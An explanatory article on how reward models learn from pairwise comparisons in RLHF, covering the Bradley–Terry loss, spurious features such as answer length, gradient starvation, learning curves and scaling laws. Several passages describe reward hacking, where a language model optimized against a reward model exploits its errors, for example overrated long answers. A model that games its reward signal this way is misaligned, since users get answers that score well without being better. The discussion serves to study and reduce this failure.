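# What a reward model learns from the first hundred comparisons

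## How a reward model is trained from comparisons

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, a score for the answer. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the family of methods that turned text predictors into chat assistants. Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, and people are poor at grading answers on an absolute scale, but most people can say which of two answers they like better. Developers therefore collect comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, two answers and a label showing which answer a judge preferred. The judge may be a person or another AI system. A model trained on these labels can score answers that no judge has seen.

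Developers usually collect many thousands of comparisons, but a reward model returns scores at every stage of training, including after the first hundred. Those early scores might reflect the quality of the answers, or some property that happened to go with quality in the pairs seen so far, such as length.

### From language model to scoring model

A reward model begins as a pretrained language model, a network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). For each token, the network computes a long list of numbers called its hidden state, and a last layer turns the hidden state into predictions about what comes next. To make a reward model, developers replace that last layer with one that outputs a single number. The new layer is usually a "linear head", which takes the hidden state at the end of the answer and returns a weighted sum of its numbers.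 Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains this design with code. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI's InstructGPT team built a reward model this way from a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3.

The head starts untrained, but the rest of the network already represents many properties of a text, such as its length, its formality, whether it uses bullet points, and perhaps whether it is correct. Here, a feature means any property of an answer that the model can represent and reward. The comparisons only have to teach the model which features to reward. This is much easier than teaching it to represent text, so even a hundred comparisons could plausibly have some effect.

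### The loss on one pair

The link between scores and labels is the Bradley–Terry model, a rule for paired comparisons that two statisticians published in 1952. Under this rule, the chance that a judge prefers answer A to answer B is

σ(score of A − score of B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. The margin of a comparison is the score of the preferred answer minus the score of the rejected one. Training minimizes the average of −log σ(margin) over the comparisons, which is large when the model assigned low probabilities to the judge's choices. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, that this is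 ordinary logistic regression on differences between scores.

A pair from Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of a course that accompanies the textbook, will serve as an example. The prompt requests a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. The preferred answer names Rayleigh scattering and explains that molecules in the air scatter short wavelengths more than long ones. The rejected answer has light interacting with the atmosphere "and stuff". Suppose an untrained head happens to give the good answer 0.2 and the bad one 0.5. The margin is −0.3, so the model puts the chance of the judge's choice at σ(−0.3), about 0.43, and the loss is −log 0.43, about 0.85. (The logarithm is the natural one. A margin of zero would cost 0.69.)

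The training algorithm adjusts the weights in the direction that raises the margin. The size of the adjustment is proportional to the factor 1 − σ(margin), which here is 0.57. If the scores are 0.9 and −0.1 after some updates, the margin has reached 1.0, the loss has dropped to 0.31 and the factor to 0.27. At a margin of 4, the factor is below 0.02 and the pair has almost no further effect on the weights. This happens whatever the reason for the large margin, even if the model ranks the pair correctly because it rewards long answers.

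In the sky example, the preferred answer is more informative, but it is also more formal, contains a technical term, and is four words longer. The reward model could raise the margin by rewarding any of these features. Zhao makes the same point with a medical question, where the judge prefers a cautious answer to a shorter one that omits an important caveat. The label does not record how much the caution counted, or how the same judge would choose between two long answers. Only further pairs in which these features do not occur together can answer those questions.

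### Why only differences count

Adding 10 to both scores in the example leaves the margin, the probability and the loss unchanged. Zhao proves that the same is true of adding any amount that depends only on the prompt. The zero point of a reward model is therefore arbitrary. The InstructGPT team set it by shifting the scores so that answers written by its labelers averaged zero.

Whatever the two answers share, including the topic and difficulty of the question, cancels out of the margin. If they are equally long, the pair gives no direct information about the value of length. A model trained on a hundred comparisons can therefore learn only about the ways those pairs of answers differ, and two answers from the same language model may not differ in many of the ways that matter.

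### What the score is for

The simplest use of a finished reward model is best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N answers to a prompt and the system returns the one with the highest score. Rejection sampling also trains the language model on the highest-scoring answers. Lambert suggests 10 to 30 answers per prompt, or more. In full RLHF, a reinforcement learning algorithm uses the scores as rewards and updates the language model so that its answers score higher. A penalty limits how far the model drifts from the original language model.

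All of these search for answers with high scores, so they also find answers that the reward model overrates. Zhao gives this as a reason for the penalty, since without it a language model can collapse onto a narrow set of answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes. A slight undeserved bonus for length may hardly change how often the reward model agrees with judges, but still greatly affect a language model trained against that reward model for long enough.

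Selection can also involve comparing scores across prompts. Lambert's lecture gives an example with five prompts and four answers to each. Taking the five highest scores in the whole table selects two answers to one prompt and none to another, whose best answer scores only 0.6. Lambert warns that this favors easy prompts. A more basic concern is that the loss doesn't put the scores of different prompts on a common scale, because the zero point is arbitrary.

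*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, a method that trains the language model itself instead of a separate reward model. It uses the same kind of logistic loss, with an answer's score defined as a constant times the log of the ratio of the answer's probability under the model being trained to its probability under the original model. Because the loss has the same form, experiments on DPO are also evidence about reward models, though less direct.

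### What "the first hundred comparisons" can mean

The phrase fits at least three situations, and evidence about one of them does not automatically carry over to the others.

Someone may have **a dataset of only a hundred comparisons** and train on it until the model stops improving. Learning curves describe this case, because they come from training separate models on datasets of different sizes. So do few-shot experiments, which test what a model can do with a handful of examples, and most of the statistical theory. A hundred comparisons can contain much less information than a hundred independent ones. InstructGPT's labelers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs, so a hundred pairs could come from three prompts. The team found that pairs from the same ranking were so strongly correlated that when it shuffled all the pairs into one dataset,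 the model overfitted in a single pass, fitting peculiarities of the training data at the expense of accuracy on new data.

Or the hundred may be **the first hundred that a model sees in a much longer run**. Lambert reports that the most common practice is a single pass through the data, so each comparison is used once. But the weights change once per batch, and batches are large. An InstructGPT batch held all the pairs from 64 prompts, or between 384 and 2,304 comparisons, minus any ties, which the team dropped. After its first update, the model had therefore already learned from more than a hundred comparisons. The team's learning rate, which sets the size of each step, fell to a tenth of its initial value by the end of the run, which favored the first batch over later ones. No published study seems to have followed a language-model reward model pair by pair through its first hundred comparisons,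 so conclusions about this case are mostly inferred from models saved early in training and from controlled tests of which features a network learns first.

The last case is **the first batch in repeated rounds of collection**. Lambert's chapter on preference data describes a typical contract with a labeling company as weekly deliveries for six weeks, with the first weeks used mainly for calibration. In *Lecture 8* of the course, Lambert puts the price of such a contract at about $500,000 and says that buyers throw out much of the first batches, so the errors in the discarded data never reach a final model. In other pipelines, the early model has more influence. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ran eight rounds and, after each one, tested the current reward model on pairs that humans had checked. For every pair it got wrong, they fetched up to eight similar ones from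 a large pool and had language models label them. For a pair it got right with 90% confidence, they fetched only one. Their starting set was already far larger than a hundred pairs, but with a set of any size, the model's errors would help determine which pairs it is trained on next. The experiments relevant to this case vary the order of the data, the starting point of training or the choice of comparisons.

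### Three sources of early error

Suppose a reward model trained on a hundred comparisons scores long answers too highly. This error could have any of three causes, and the effect of more data depends on which one it is.

A **sampling accident** is a pattern that appears in a small set of comparisons by chance. If length doesn't affect the judge's choices, the longer answer should win about 50 comparisons in 100, but it could easily win 58 by chance, and a model trained on those comparisons may learn to reward length. Answers also differ in many other features, and a few of these are bound to match the labels by chance. Disagreement between judges makes this worse. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, so another judge would have reversed roughly a quarter of the labels. These accidental patterns fade as the sample grows, so models trained on small samples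 should differ more from one another. *Reward Learning from Best-of-$N$ Preference Data* (2026), which trained linear heads on language models with fixed weights, reports higher variance with fewer comparisons for several base models.

**Data bias** is a spurious pattern in the source of the comparisons. A feature is spurious if it predicts the labels without making an answer better. Lambert's examples include judges who put too much weight on an answer's opening words, favor long or heavily formatted answers, or prefer answers that repeat their own opinions. More comparisons from the same judges repeat the pattern, so the model learns it more exactly. Different data might help. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026), for instance, uses ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ in a spurious feature, so any difference in their scores shows that the model rewards that feature.

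More data can reduce one part of a model's error and leave another, as an experiment in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows. The researchers trained small networks on comparisons among 16 artificial items. When the labels followed the Bradley–Terry rule, the average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 percentage points with 128 comparisons to 2.8 with 131,072. When they altered the labels so that no set of scores could reproduce them, the error fell only from 10.2 points to 6.6. In both cases, going from 128 comparisons to 512 made almost no difference. The error that more data didn't remove came from a mismatch between the labels and the model, so it is only an analogy for data bias. Data bias is arguably worse, because a preference for long answers fits the Bradley–Terry rule, and a model that has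 learned it will look accurate on new comparisons from the same judges.

**Path dependence** is a lasting effect of the order of a model's training data, separate from the effect of the data itself. It cannot occur if developers train only the linear head, add a mild penalty on large weights and continue until the loss stops falling, because there is then exactly one best solution and every order leads to it. It becomes possible when the whole network is trained or when training stops after one pass, and both are true of a typical reward model. When comparisons arrive in repeated rounds, a warm start, in which developers continue training the existing model on the new data, can preserve the effects of order. Going back to the original language model and training on all the data together removes any trace of which round came first. The error-driven retrieval of Liu and colleagues is a separate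 case, because the early model affects which comparisons are added as well as when.

Whether more data undoes path dependence is an empirical question. Later comparisons might overwrite what the model learned from the early ones, in which case the next few thousand comparisons would correct a sampling accident in the first hundred of a long run. Or the model might already rank most pairs correctly by length when the later comparisons arrive, so that they produce small errors and weak corrections, and the accident would do permanent damage.

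A single overrated long answer doesn't show which of the three errors caused it, but experiments can separate them. Retraining from the original language model on a much larger sample from the same source should remove an accident but not a data bias. Detecting path dependence requires training on the same comparisons in several orders and checking whether differences between the resulting models depend on which comparisons came first.

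## What the mathematics predicts for a small sample

The simplest reward model to analyze keeps its features fixed and learns only their weights, as when developers freeze the language model and train only the linear head. If φ is the list of an answer's features and θ is the list of their weights, the score is θ·φ, the sum of each feature times its weight. For one comparison, Δφ is the features of the preferred answer minus those of the rejected one, so the margin between their scores is θ·Δφ.

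Most developers train the whole network, so these results are exact only for the head. They are an approximate guide to the rest of the network, and probably a more accurate one early in training, before the features have changed much.

### The first step

Each pair pushes the weights in the direction of its own Δφ, with strength 1 − σ(margin). If all the weights start at zero, every margin is zero and every pair pushes with strength ½. Averaging over the data gives the first update:

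θ after one step = (η/2) μ

Here η is the learning rate and μ is the mean feature difference Δφ over all the comparisons. At this point, each feature's weight is proportional to how much more of that feature the preferred answers had on average. Every pair counts equally, regardless of how well the model predicts it, and no feature's weight depends on any other feature.

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, derive this for DPO and note that reward modeling is the special case in which DPO's constant β equals 1 and the starting weights are zero. It follows that a spurious feature gains weight from the very first step whenever its mean difference isn't zero. (Im and Li (2024), in *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback*, prove a similar result for DPO training on several behaviors at once.)

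In a hypothetical sample of 100 comparisons, the two answers always differ in length, and the longer one wins 60 times. Correctness differs in only 20 pairs, and the correct answer wins 18 of those. Length does not predict the winner within those 20, because the correct answer is longer in 9 of its 18 wins and 1 of its 2 losses. The difference in a feature is +1 when the preferred answer has more of it, −1 when the rejected answer does, and 0 when they are equal. The mean difference is (60 − 40)/100 = 0.20 for length and (18 − 2)/100 = 0.16 for correctness.

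So after one step, length has the larger weight, even though it predicted the label in only 60% of the pairs where it differed, compared with 90% for correctness. The mean difference depends on both how often a feature differs and how well it predicts the label when it does. Two answers to the same prompt almost always differ in length, but often both are correct or both are wrong. This is a reason to expect the reward model to learn length early, even before considering anything about language models or judges.

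Early in training, a feature also contributes more to the reward model's score if the network represents it with larger numbers. If the numbers representing length are twice as large, the mean difference doubles, and so does the weight after one step. Length's contribution to the score is weight times value, so it becomes four times as large. This advantage is gone by the end of training, because half the weight on doubled numbers gives the same score.

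### Where training settles

After the first step the margins are no longer zero and the strengths start to differ. Moya and colleagues handle this by replacing the logistic curve with its tangent at zero, so that the strength 1 − σ(margin) becomes ½ − margin/4. For a reward model, the average push on the weights is then

½ μ − ¼ Σθ,

where Σ is a table of averages with one row and one column per feature. Each diagonal entry is the average squared difference of one feature. Each off-diagonal entry is the average product of two features' differences, and shows whether the two tend to go together. The push disappears when Σθ = 2μ, or Σθ = (2/β)μ for DPO in general. This is the linearized resting point.

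In the example, length and correctness are balanced against each other, so the off-diagonal entry of Σ is zero. The diagonal entries are 1 for length and 0.20 for correctness. The resting weights are 2 × 0.20/1 = 0.4 for length and 2 × 0.16/0.20 = 1.6 for correctness. Dividing by Σ cancels the advantage length got from differing in every pair.

| | Length | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the feature differs | 100 | 20 |
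| Share of those won by the longer or correct answer | 60% | 90% |
| Mean feature difference | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Weight after one step (η = 0.1) | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| Weight at the linearized resting point | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Weight in an exact logistic fit | about 0.47 | about 2.3 |

With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight on correctness overtakes the weight on length at about the 25th step, when both are near 0.18. By then the length weight has moved almost halfway to its final value, and the correctness weight about a ninth of the way. A model trained on the same 100 pairs would therefore give length more weight than correctness if training stopped before this step, and less if training ran to the end.

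However, length keeps a weight of 0.47, so the model gives the longer of two equally correct answers a 62% chance of being preferred, which is close to what the data showed. Further training on these 100 pairs won't change that, because the weight is part of the best fit rather than a leftover from the first step.

The gap between 1.6 and 2.3 comes from the tangent approximation. Moya and colleagues put its error below 0.02 for margins up to 1 and below 0.12 for margins up to 2. At the resting point in the example, a pair whose preferred answer is both longer and correct has a margin of 2. The formula ranks the two features in the right order, but it understates the weight on correctness by almost a third.

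### When more data leaves the spurious weight in place

Moya and colleagues call the features that determine how good an answer is causal, and solve the resting-point equation for the weights of the spurious ones. Their theorem is that these are "generically" not zero if either of two conditions holds. One is that the spurious feature has a nonzero mean difference. The other is that it is correlated with a causal feature across the pairs, in which case some of the weight that belongs to the causal feature leaks into the spurious one. For a single causal feature c and a single spurious feature s, the solution is short enough to write out:

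θ_s = (2/β) (Σ_cc μ_s − Σ_cs μ_c) / (Σ_cc Σ_ss − Σ_cs²)

In the example Σ_cs is zero, so the whole weight on length comes from its mean difference.

This formula doesn't include the number of comparisons. A larger sample from the same source gives more precise estimates of the same μ and Σ, so the model settles closer to the same spurious weight. Moya and colleagues turn this into a bound on how far a trained model falls short of the best one for the setting where people use it. One part of the bound, the estimation error, shrinks roughly as the inverse square root of the number of comparisons. The other part comes from the difference between training data and use, and doesn't shrink with more comparisons. This second part does harm only if the link between the spurious feature and quality changes after training, but training a language model to produce high-scoring answers is quite likely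 to change that link.

"Generically" means that the spurious weight is zero only if the two terms in the numerator cancel exactly. This happens in an ordinary case. Suppose the judge follows the Bradley–Terry rule and cares only about correctness, and longer answers are more often correct. Longer answers then win more often, so both conditions of the theorem hold. But for small margins, such a judge's labels make μ equal to half of Σ times the judge's weights, so solving Σθ = 2μ returns those weights, including the zero for length. This result doesn't depend on the small-margin assumption. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the exact minimum of the loss recovers the preferences of any Bradley–Terry judge whose scores the model can represent.

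If a spurious weight survives unlimited data and complete training, it must have another cause. The judge may respond to length, which is the plainest form of data bias. The judge's choices may not fit the Bradley–Terry rule. Or the model may have incomplete information about what the judge saw, so that length adds information. For example, a reward model that can't check a proof may predict the judge's choices better by using length, because careful proofs are longer.

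Moya and colleagues' test on a small neural network was of this last kind. A hidden quality score determined the preferences. The network received a scrambled mixture of noisy causal features, spurious features, and a shortcut feature that tracked quality with much less noise than the causal ones. When the team reversed the spurious correlations, the network ranked about 25% of pairs correctly, and that share hardly changed as the training set grew from 2,000 pairs to 128,000.

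One of their linear experiments is harder to reconcile with Pukdee and colleagues' result. The simulated judge used only causal features, yet accuracy under a reversed correlation levelled off just below chance as the training set grew from 200 pairs to 50,000. This may be partly because the team capped the overall size of the weight vector at 1, which favors spreading weight over correlated features.

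### A spurious weight that comes and goes

A spurious feature can gain weight early in training even when the judge is ideal. In one example, a useful feature and a spurious feature each have an average squared difference of 1, and their differences have a correlation of 0.8. The judge looks only at the useful feature, and data is plentiful. The first step gives the spurious feature 80% as much weight as the useful one because it can't correct for the correlation. Under the linearized equations with a learning rate of 0.1, the spurious weight peaks at about step 55, at a third of the weight the judge places on the useful feature. It falls to half of that peak only at about step 215. The decline is slow because only the minority of pairs in which the two features disagree help separate their effects.

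Moya and colleagues saw something similar when they trained linear models on 10,000 comparisons from a simulated judge of this kind. The spurious weight overshot their formula's prediction, then drifted downward, but was still too high after 15,000 steps. They attribute the mismatch to margins that had grown too large for the tangent approximation to hold. The linearized equations predict a rise and fall when the features are correlated, so large margins probably aren't needed to explain the overshoot itself.

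This case seems most relevant to a model that has seen the first hundred comparisons of a much longer run. Such a model can favor length even when the judges are unbiased and the sample is typical. Further optimization removes the error, whether on new data or the same data.

### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem assumes a fixed set of features, a score that is a weighted sum of them, and margins well below 1. It therefore doesn't cover a network that changes its features during training, or the late stage in which a model ranks many pairs with confidence. In the linear model, an interaction such as "length counts only in explanations" has to be a feature from the start, since training can't create one. The division into causal and spurious features is also a simplification. If longer answers are more complete, some of the weight on length stands in for completeness, and it isn't obvious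 how much of that weight is an error.

The theorem is also about the limit of unlimited data. For 100 comparisons and 4,096 features, the estimation part of the bound exceeds 160, which is too loose to rule anything out, since even an untrained model is within 0.69 of the best possible result. The formulas for the first step and the resting point are more useful for small samples, because they work for any set of comparisons once μ and Σ are averages over that set. But those averages include the random variation in the sample.

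### How much chance can produce in a hundred pairs

An irrelevant feature that differs in every pair has a 50% chance of agreeing with the label each time. The chance that it agrees at least 60 times in 100 is about 0.028. Among 1,000 independent features of this kind, about 28 will look at least as predictive as length does in the example. Another 28 or so will disagree with the label at least 60 times, and a model can use those just as well by giving them negative weights.

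A small sample can also hide or exaggerate a real preference. If judges prefer the longer answer 60% of the time, 95% of samples of 100 comparisons will show a rate between roughly 50% and 70%. One team could see no preference for length in its hundred comparisons, while another team with the same judges sees a strong one. A sample of 1,000 comparisons is much more reliable, since an irrelevant feature would reach 600 agreements less than once in a billion tries.

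A feature that differs in 20 pairs and is unrelated to quality would match 18 or more of the labels about once in 5,000 tries. Chance is therefore over a hundred times less likely to produce the example's result for correctness than its result for length. The first step still gives length more weight, because gradient descent doesn't take statistical significance into account.

The accidental correlations also add up. Llama-3.1-8B, the language model on which Pukdee and colleagues trained linear heads, has a hidden state of 4,096 numbers. Suppose, unrealistically, that these were length, correctness and 4,094 irrelevant features, all independent and of equal size. After one step on the 100 pairs, the model compares two new answers, one of which is both longer and correct. In units of η/2, length and correctness contribute 0.20 and 0.16 to the margin. The irrelevant features contribute about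 0.1 each, with random signs, so their total is typically about 6.4 in size. The model would prefer the correct answer about 52% of the time. Any reward model that does much better than this after a hundred comparisons must have a representation in which the useful features are large compared with the irrelevant ones. That representation would have to come mostly from pretraining, because a hundred labels can't do much to create it.

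### More features than comparisons

A linear head fits a set of labels perfectly if it gives every pair a positive margin. If none of the 100 difference vectors Δφ is a linear combination of the others, the 100 equations θ·Δφ = 1 in the thousands of unknown weights θ have a solution. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in some pairs only flips the signs of their difference vectors, so a solution still exists. The head can therefore fit every possible labelling of the 100 pairs, including one decided by coin tosses. With 4,096 dimensions, this remains true for up to 4,096 pairs in general position, and at 8,192 pairs the head can still fit about half of all possible labellings.

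Perfect accuracy on the first hundred training comparisons is no evidence that a reward model has learned anything about quality. If judges disagree on a quarter of the pairs, its reward head can fit the labels that reflect one judge's idiosyncrasies as exactly as it fits the rest.

The assumption of independence fails for pairs from the same ranking. Nine answers to one prompt give 36 feature differences, all of which are combinations of eight of them. Three such rankings supply 108 comparisons but carry information about at most 24 directions in feature space. The head can normally still fit any ranking of the nine answers, so perfect accuracy is as uninformative as before.

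Many sets of weights fit all 100 comparisons perfectly, so the final weights depend on where training starts, which optimizer it uses and when it stops, as well as on the data. The theorem of Moya and colleagues requires the 4,096 × 4,096 table Σ to be invertible. With only 100 pairs it can't be, so the resting-point equation has infinitely many solutions. The exact logistic loss has no minimum, because doubling any weights that rank every pair correctly lowers it.

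In plain gradient descent, every update adds some multiple of each Δφ to the weights, so a head that starts at zero is always a weighted sum of the 100 differences. Its score for a new answer measures how closely that answer lines up with the ways in which preferred answers differed from rejected ones. The comparisons don't change the weights in the 3,996 or more directions in which no pair differed. If developers start the head with small random weights, as they often do, the model's preferences in those directions remain random. A penalty on large weights would slowly shrink these random weights.

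The representation also determines which pairs have the most influence. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, show that a pair's push on the linear head has size

(1 − σ(margin)) × (distance between the two answers' hidden states).

The first factor is the model's error. The second is large for any two answers that the network represents very differently, even if the model already ranks them correctly. For the rest of the network, the distance between the two representations gives only an upper limit on the size of the gradient, and only under a smoothness assumption. But when Xie and colleagues grouped pairs with nearly the same error and measured the full gradients, they found that the gradients still grew with this distance.

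Two pairs illustrate the problem. In one, the preferred answer refuses a harmful request and the rejected answer complies. In the other, both answers contain nearly the same code, but one has a logical error that makes it useless. The refusal pair moves the weights much more because its two answers look entirely different, while the two code answers look almost identical. Across the pairs in RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, reasoning questions had the smallest distances between answers and the weakest gradients.

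This matters most at the start, when the error factor is ½ for every pair and only the distance determines how strongly each pair changes the model. A few pairs with very different answers can then set the direction of the first updates. This is sometimes fine, since the judge may have cared about a large difference such as refusing a harmful request. But the model learns fine distinctions of correctness late, and they may stay underweighted for a long time. Xie and colleagues trained reward models on 80,000 pairs with a modified loss that divides each pair's contribution by its distance, and reported gains of over 5% on RewardBench's reasoning questions.

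### Gradient starvation

One feature can also slow the learning of another. Once length has given a pair a large margin, the factor 1 − σ(margin) is small for every feature in that pair, including correctness. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation. The paper analyzes a classifier for which one feature appears in every example of a class and a second feature in only some of them. Each feature identifies the class perfectly when present, but the network learns the rarer one more slowly because it already classifies the examples containing that feature correctly using the common one.

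In the 100-pair example there is hardly any starvation, because length predicts the labels too weakly. In a modified example, the longer answer wins 95 times, including in all 20 pairs where correctness differs. The correct answer still wins 18 of those 20, so the mean difference for correctness is still 0.16 and the first step changes its weight by the same amount as before. Length, however, now has a mean difference of 0.90, and its weight grows much faster. If that weight reaches its final value of about 2.85 while the weight on correctness is still near zero, the gradient for correctness will have fallen to about a ninth of its initial size. In the exact fit, correctness ends up with a weight of about 1.2, compared with 2.3 in the original example, although it predicts the labels exactly as well.

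Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) formally define the idea in *Gradient Starvation*. One feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained model's response to the second. They prove that this happens between two features of unequal strength whose learning is weakly coupled. For the proof, they treat the network as linear in its parameters, an approximation that becomes exact for infinitely wide networks.

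They also show this in a small experiment, in which a network with 500 hidden units learned to separate two classes of points in a plane. At first, no straight line could separate the classes, and the network used both coordinates. The researchers then shifted the points slightly, so that the horizontal coordinate alone was just enough to separate the classes. The network ignored the vertical coordinate and drew its boundary very close to the data. Longer training, a different optimizer and several standard forms of regularization made no difference.

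These results are about classifying single examples, and Moya and colleagues object that such theories don't extend to preference learning. The objection seems weak for a linear reward, because the loss on a comparison is the ordinary logistic loss applied to Δφ, with the same shrinking factor. For a full network trained on comparisons, starvation is a plausible but unproven mechanism.

Starvation can sometimes help. Pezeshki and colleagues point out that it can act as regularization, since a dominant feature that holds up on new data keeps the network from learning weaker ones that would lead to overfitting. A reward model that learned correctness strongly and early would learn less of the 28 accidental features in every thousand. Length can also protect against overfitting, as long as it stays linked to quality.

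Starvation also doesn't have to be permanent. In the modified example, a pair in which a short correct answer beats a long wrong one would have a margin of about −2.85 while the weight on correctness is still near zero. It would push that weight up with strength 0.945, as much as 17 pairs in which the correct answer is also the longer one. A model that relies heavily on length is therefore very sensitive to counterexamples. But if longer answers win 95% of the time and correctness differs in only a fifth of pairs, a hundred comparisons may not contain any counterexamples.

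## How accuracy grows with the number of comparisons

A reward model can fit any hundred labels perfectly, so researchers test it on comparisons it wasn't trained on. A learning curve shows how performance on those comparisons changes with the size of the training set. Researchers usually train a separate model for each size.

### The 2,000-comparison threshold

Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI produced an early set of curves in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters with the GPT-3 architecture. Human labels were too expensive for a study of this size, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and counted whichever answer it scored higher as the preferred one. Researchers call such a stand-in a gold reward model. The team generated 100,000 comparisons this way and set aside 10%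 for testing.

Gao and colleagues found that with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size had a test loss barely better than chance. Above that, all the models improved with more data. The larger ones generally improved faster, but they didn't start improving much earlier than the small ones. Gao and colleagues warn that this last result contradicts some of OpenAI's other internal findings and may be an artifact of their setup.

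A reward model can rank pairs well above chance even when its loss is near chance. A model that ranks 70% of pairs correctly, but with margins of only 0.05, has a loss of about 0.68, compared with 0.69 for guessing. Margins are this small at the start of any training run. However, the threshold also appeared in the gold reward model's scores after the team optimized answers against the trained models. This optimization depends mainly on how a model orders answers, so the models with near-chance loss were probably poor at ranking too.

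A model trained on few comparisons in a single pass also takes few update steps, so the threshold might have appeared only because training was too short. To check, Gao and colleagues trained for four passes over the same comparisons instead of one. The gold score didn't change, whereas a single pass over four times as much data did substantially better. This would be expected if sampling accidents were the main problem, because repeating a small dataset also repeats its accidental patterns.

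### Curves for newer models

The threshold does not hold for at least one widely used newer model. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter chat model from Meta. Their data came from MultiPref, in which four people judged each comparison. They trained on one randomly chosen judgment per comparison, tested against the majority view, and repeated the experiment with 30 random splits of the data.

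Their smallest training set held about 580 comparisons after they dropped ties. After two passes over it, the ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model ranked 71.8% of test pairs correctly. Ten times as much data raised this to 74.2%. The model therefore gained about nine-tenths of its final advantage over guessing from 580 comparisons, far fewer than the GPT-3 models needed to begin learning. Scores in the low 70s may also be close to a ceiling, since InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, although the majority choice of four people should be easier to predict than one person's choice.

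Tao, Du and Li (2025), in *Limited Preference Data?*, trained reward models on between 100 and 50,000 comparisons. They kept the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fixed and trained a small two-layer network on its hidden states. The comparisons came from HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. For each test prompt, the reward model picked the best of 16 answers, and a separate gold reward model scored the pick. The average gold score was 0.68 with 100 comparisons and 1.43 with 1,000.

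The gold scale has no natural zero, so 0.68 doesn't show how much better the 100-comparison model was than a random pick. The increase from 100 to 1,000 comparisons is more informative, because it means the 1,000-comparison model was well above chance unless the 100-comparison model was worse than random. A thousand comparisons is again below the old threshold. How much a reward model learns from a hundred is much less certain.

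That value also depends on the training method. Tao and colleagues trained a second network to produce slightly altered copies of the hidden states, then paired altered versions of preferred answers with altered versions of rejected ones. This quadrupled the dataset without new labels and raised the score at 100 comparisons from 0.68 to 0.93. The low score at 100 was therefore partly due to how the small network used its labels. The altered copies may have made it rely less on details of individual answers, which plain repetition would not do.

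Several things could explain why these models did better than Gao and colleagues'. Meta had already tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on preference data, so part of the learning may have happened before the first comparison. The judges and tests also differed. Model size alone is a weak explanation, because the threshold changed little across a thousandfold range of sizes in the original study.

The choice of comparisons matters as well as their number. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, collected labels from a gold reward model in rounds of as few as 125 and retrained after every round. Several of their selection rules gave results that varied a lot between runs. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, matched or beat ordinary datasets with as little as a sixth of the labels by choosing which answers to compare. More data doesn't help with everything.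 *WorldPM* (2025), which trained on about 15 million preference pairs, found no upward trend on tests of subjective preference.

### The square-root-log law

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of dataset size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. The greatest improvement in answer quality that a reward model can support grows roughly as

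√(min(log M, K)),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is how far the final system may depart from the original language model. K is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-N sampling it is usually taken to be log N − (N − 1)/N, which comes to 1.8 for the best of 16 answers and 8.0 for the best of 8,192.

In this argument, the quality of each answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution. The best of m draws is about √(2 log m) standard deviations above the average, which grows very slowly with m. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, so they can't reveal an answer better than the best of 2M. Limiting the departure from the original model to K also caps the improvement, at √(2K) standard deviations, because picking a rare answer reliably requires a large change in behavior. The lower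 of the two caps applies.

Aouad and colleagues also show that a suitable set of comparisons can achieve growth of this form. If every answer in a group is compared with every other, error-free labels give the whole order. A group of 14 answers needs 91 comparisons, and the best answer is on average 1.7 standard deviations above the mean. With 10,000 comparisons, the group can have 141 answers and the best is on average about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, so about a hundred times as many labels raise the gain by only about half.

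This theory leaves out the features that answers share. It treats each answer's quality as independent of every other's, so learning that one careful answer is good doesn't help predict whether the next careful answer is good. A real reward model is useful because it can generalize from one to the other, so the theory is better evidence for the shape of the curve than for how a model achieves it.

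The experiments tested the formula in a more realistic setting. A 70-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts, with 300 pairs per prompt. The researchers trained all the weights of Qwen3 base models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, in one pass over up to 300,000 comparisons. They then ran best-of-N sampling on 128 new prompts, with N up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold score at each M.

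For the smallest model with error-free labels, the curve a + b√(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. But a + b log M explained 99.0%, and a statistical test couldn't distinguish it from the square-root curve. When the team flipped about a third of the labels, a + b log M fitted the smallest model's peaks slightly better. The square-root curve had a clear advantage only for the two larger models with error-free labels. The experiments are strong evidence that returns diminish roughly logarithmically, but weaker evidence for the square root.

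Going from 100 to 10,000 comparisons multiplies √(log M) by √2, or about 1.4. The gain may grow by a different factor, because the fitted curve also includes the constant a. If a is negative, for example, the factor is larger.

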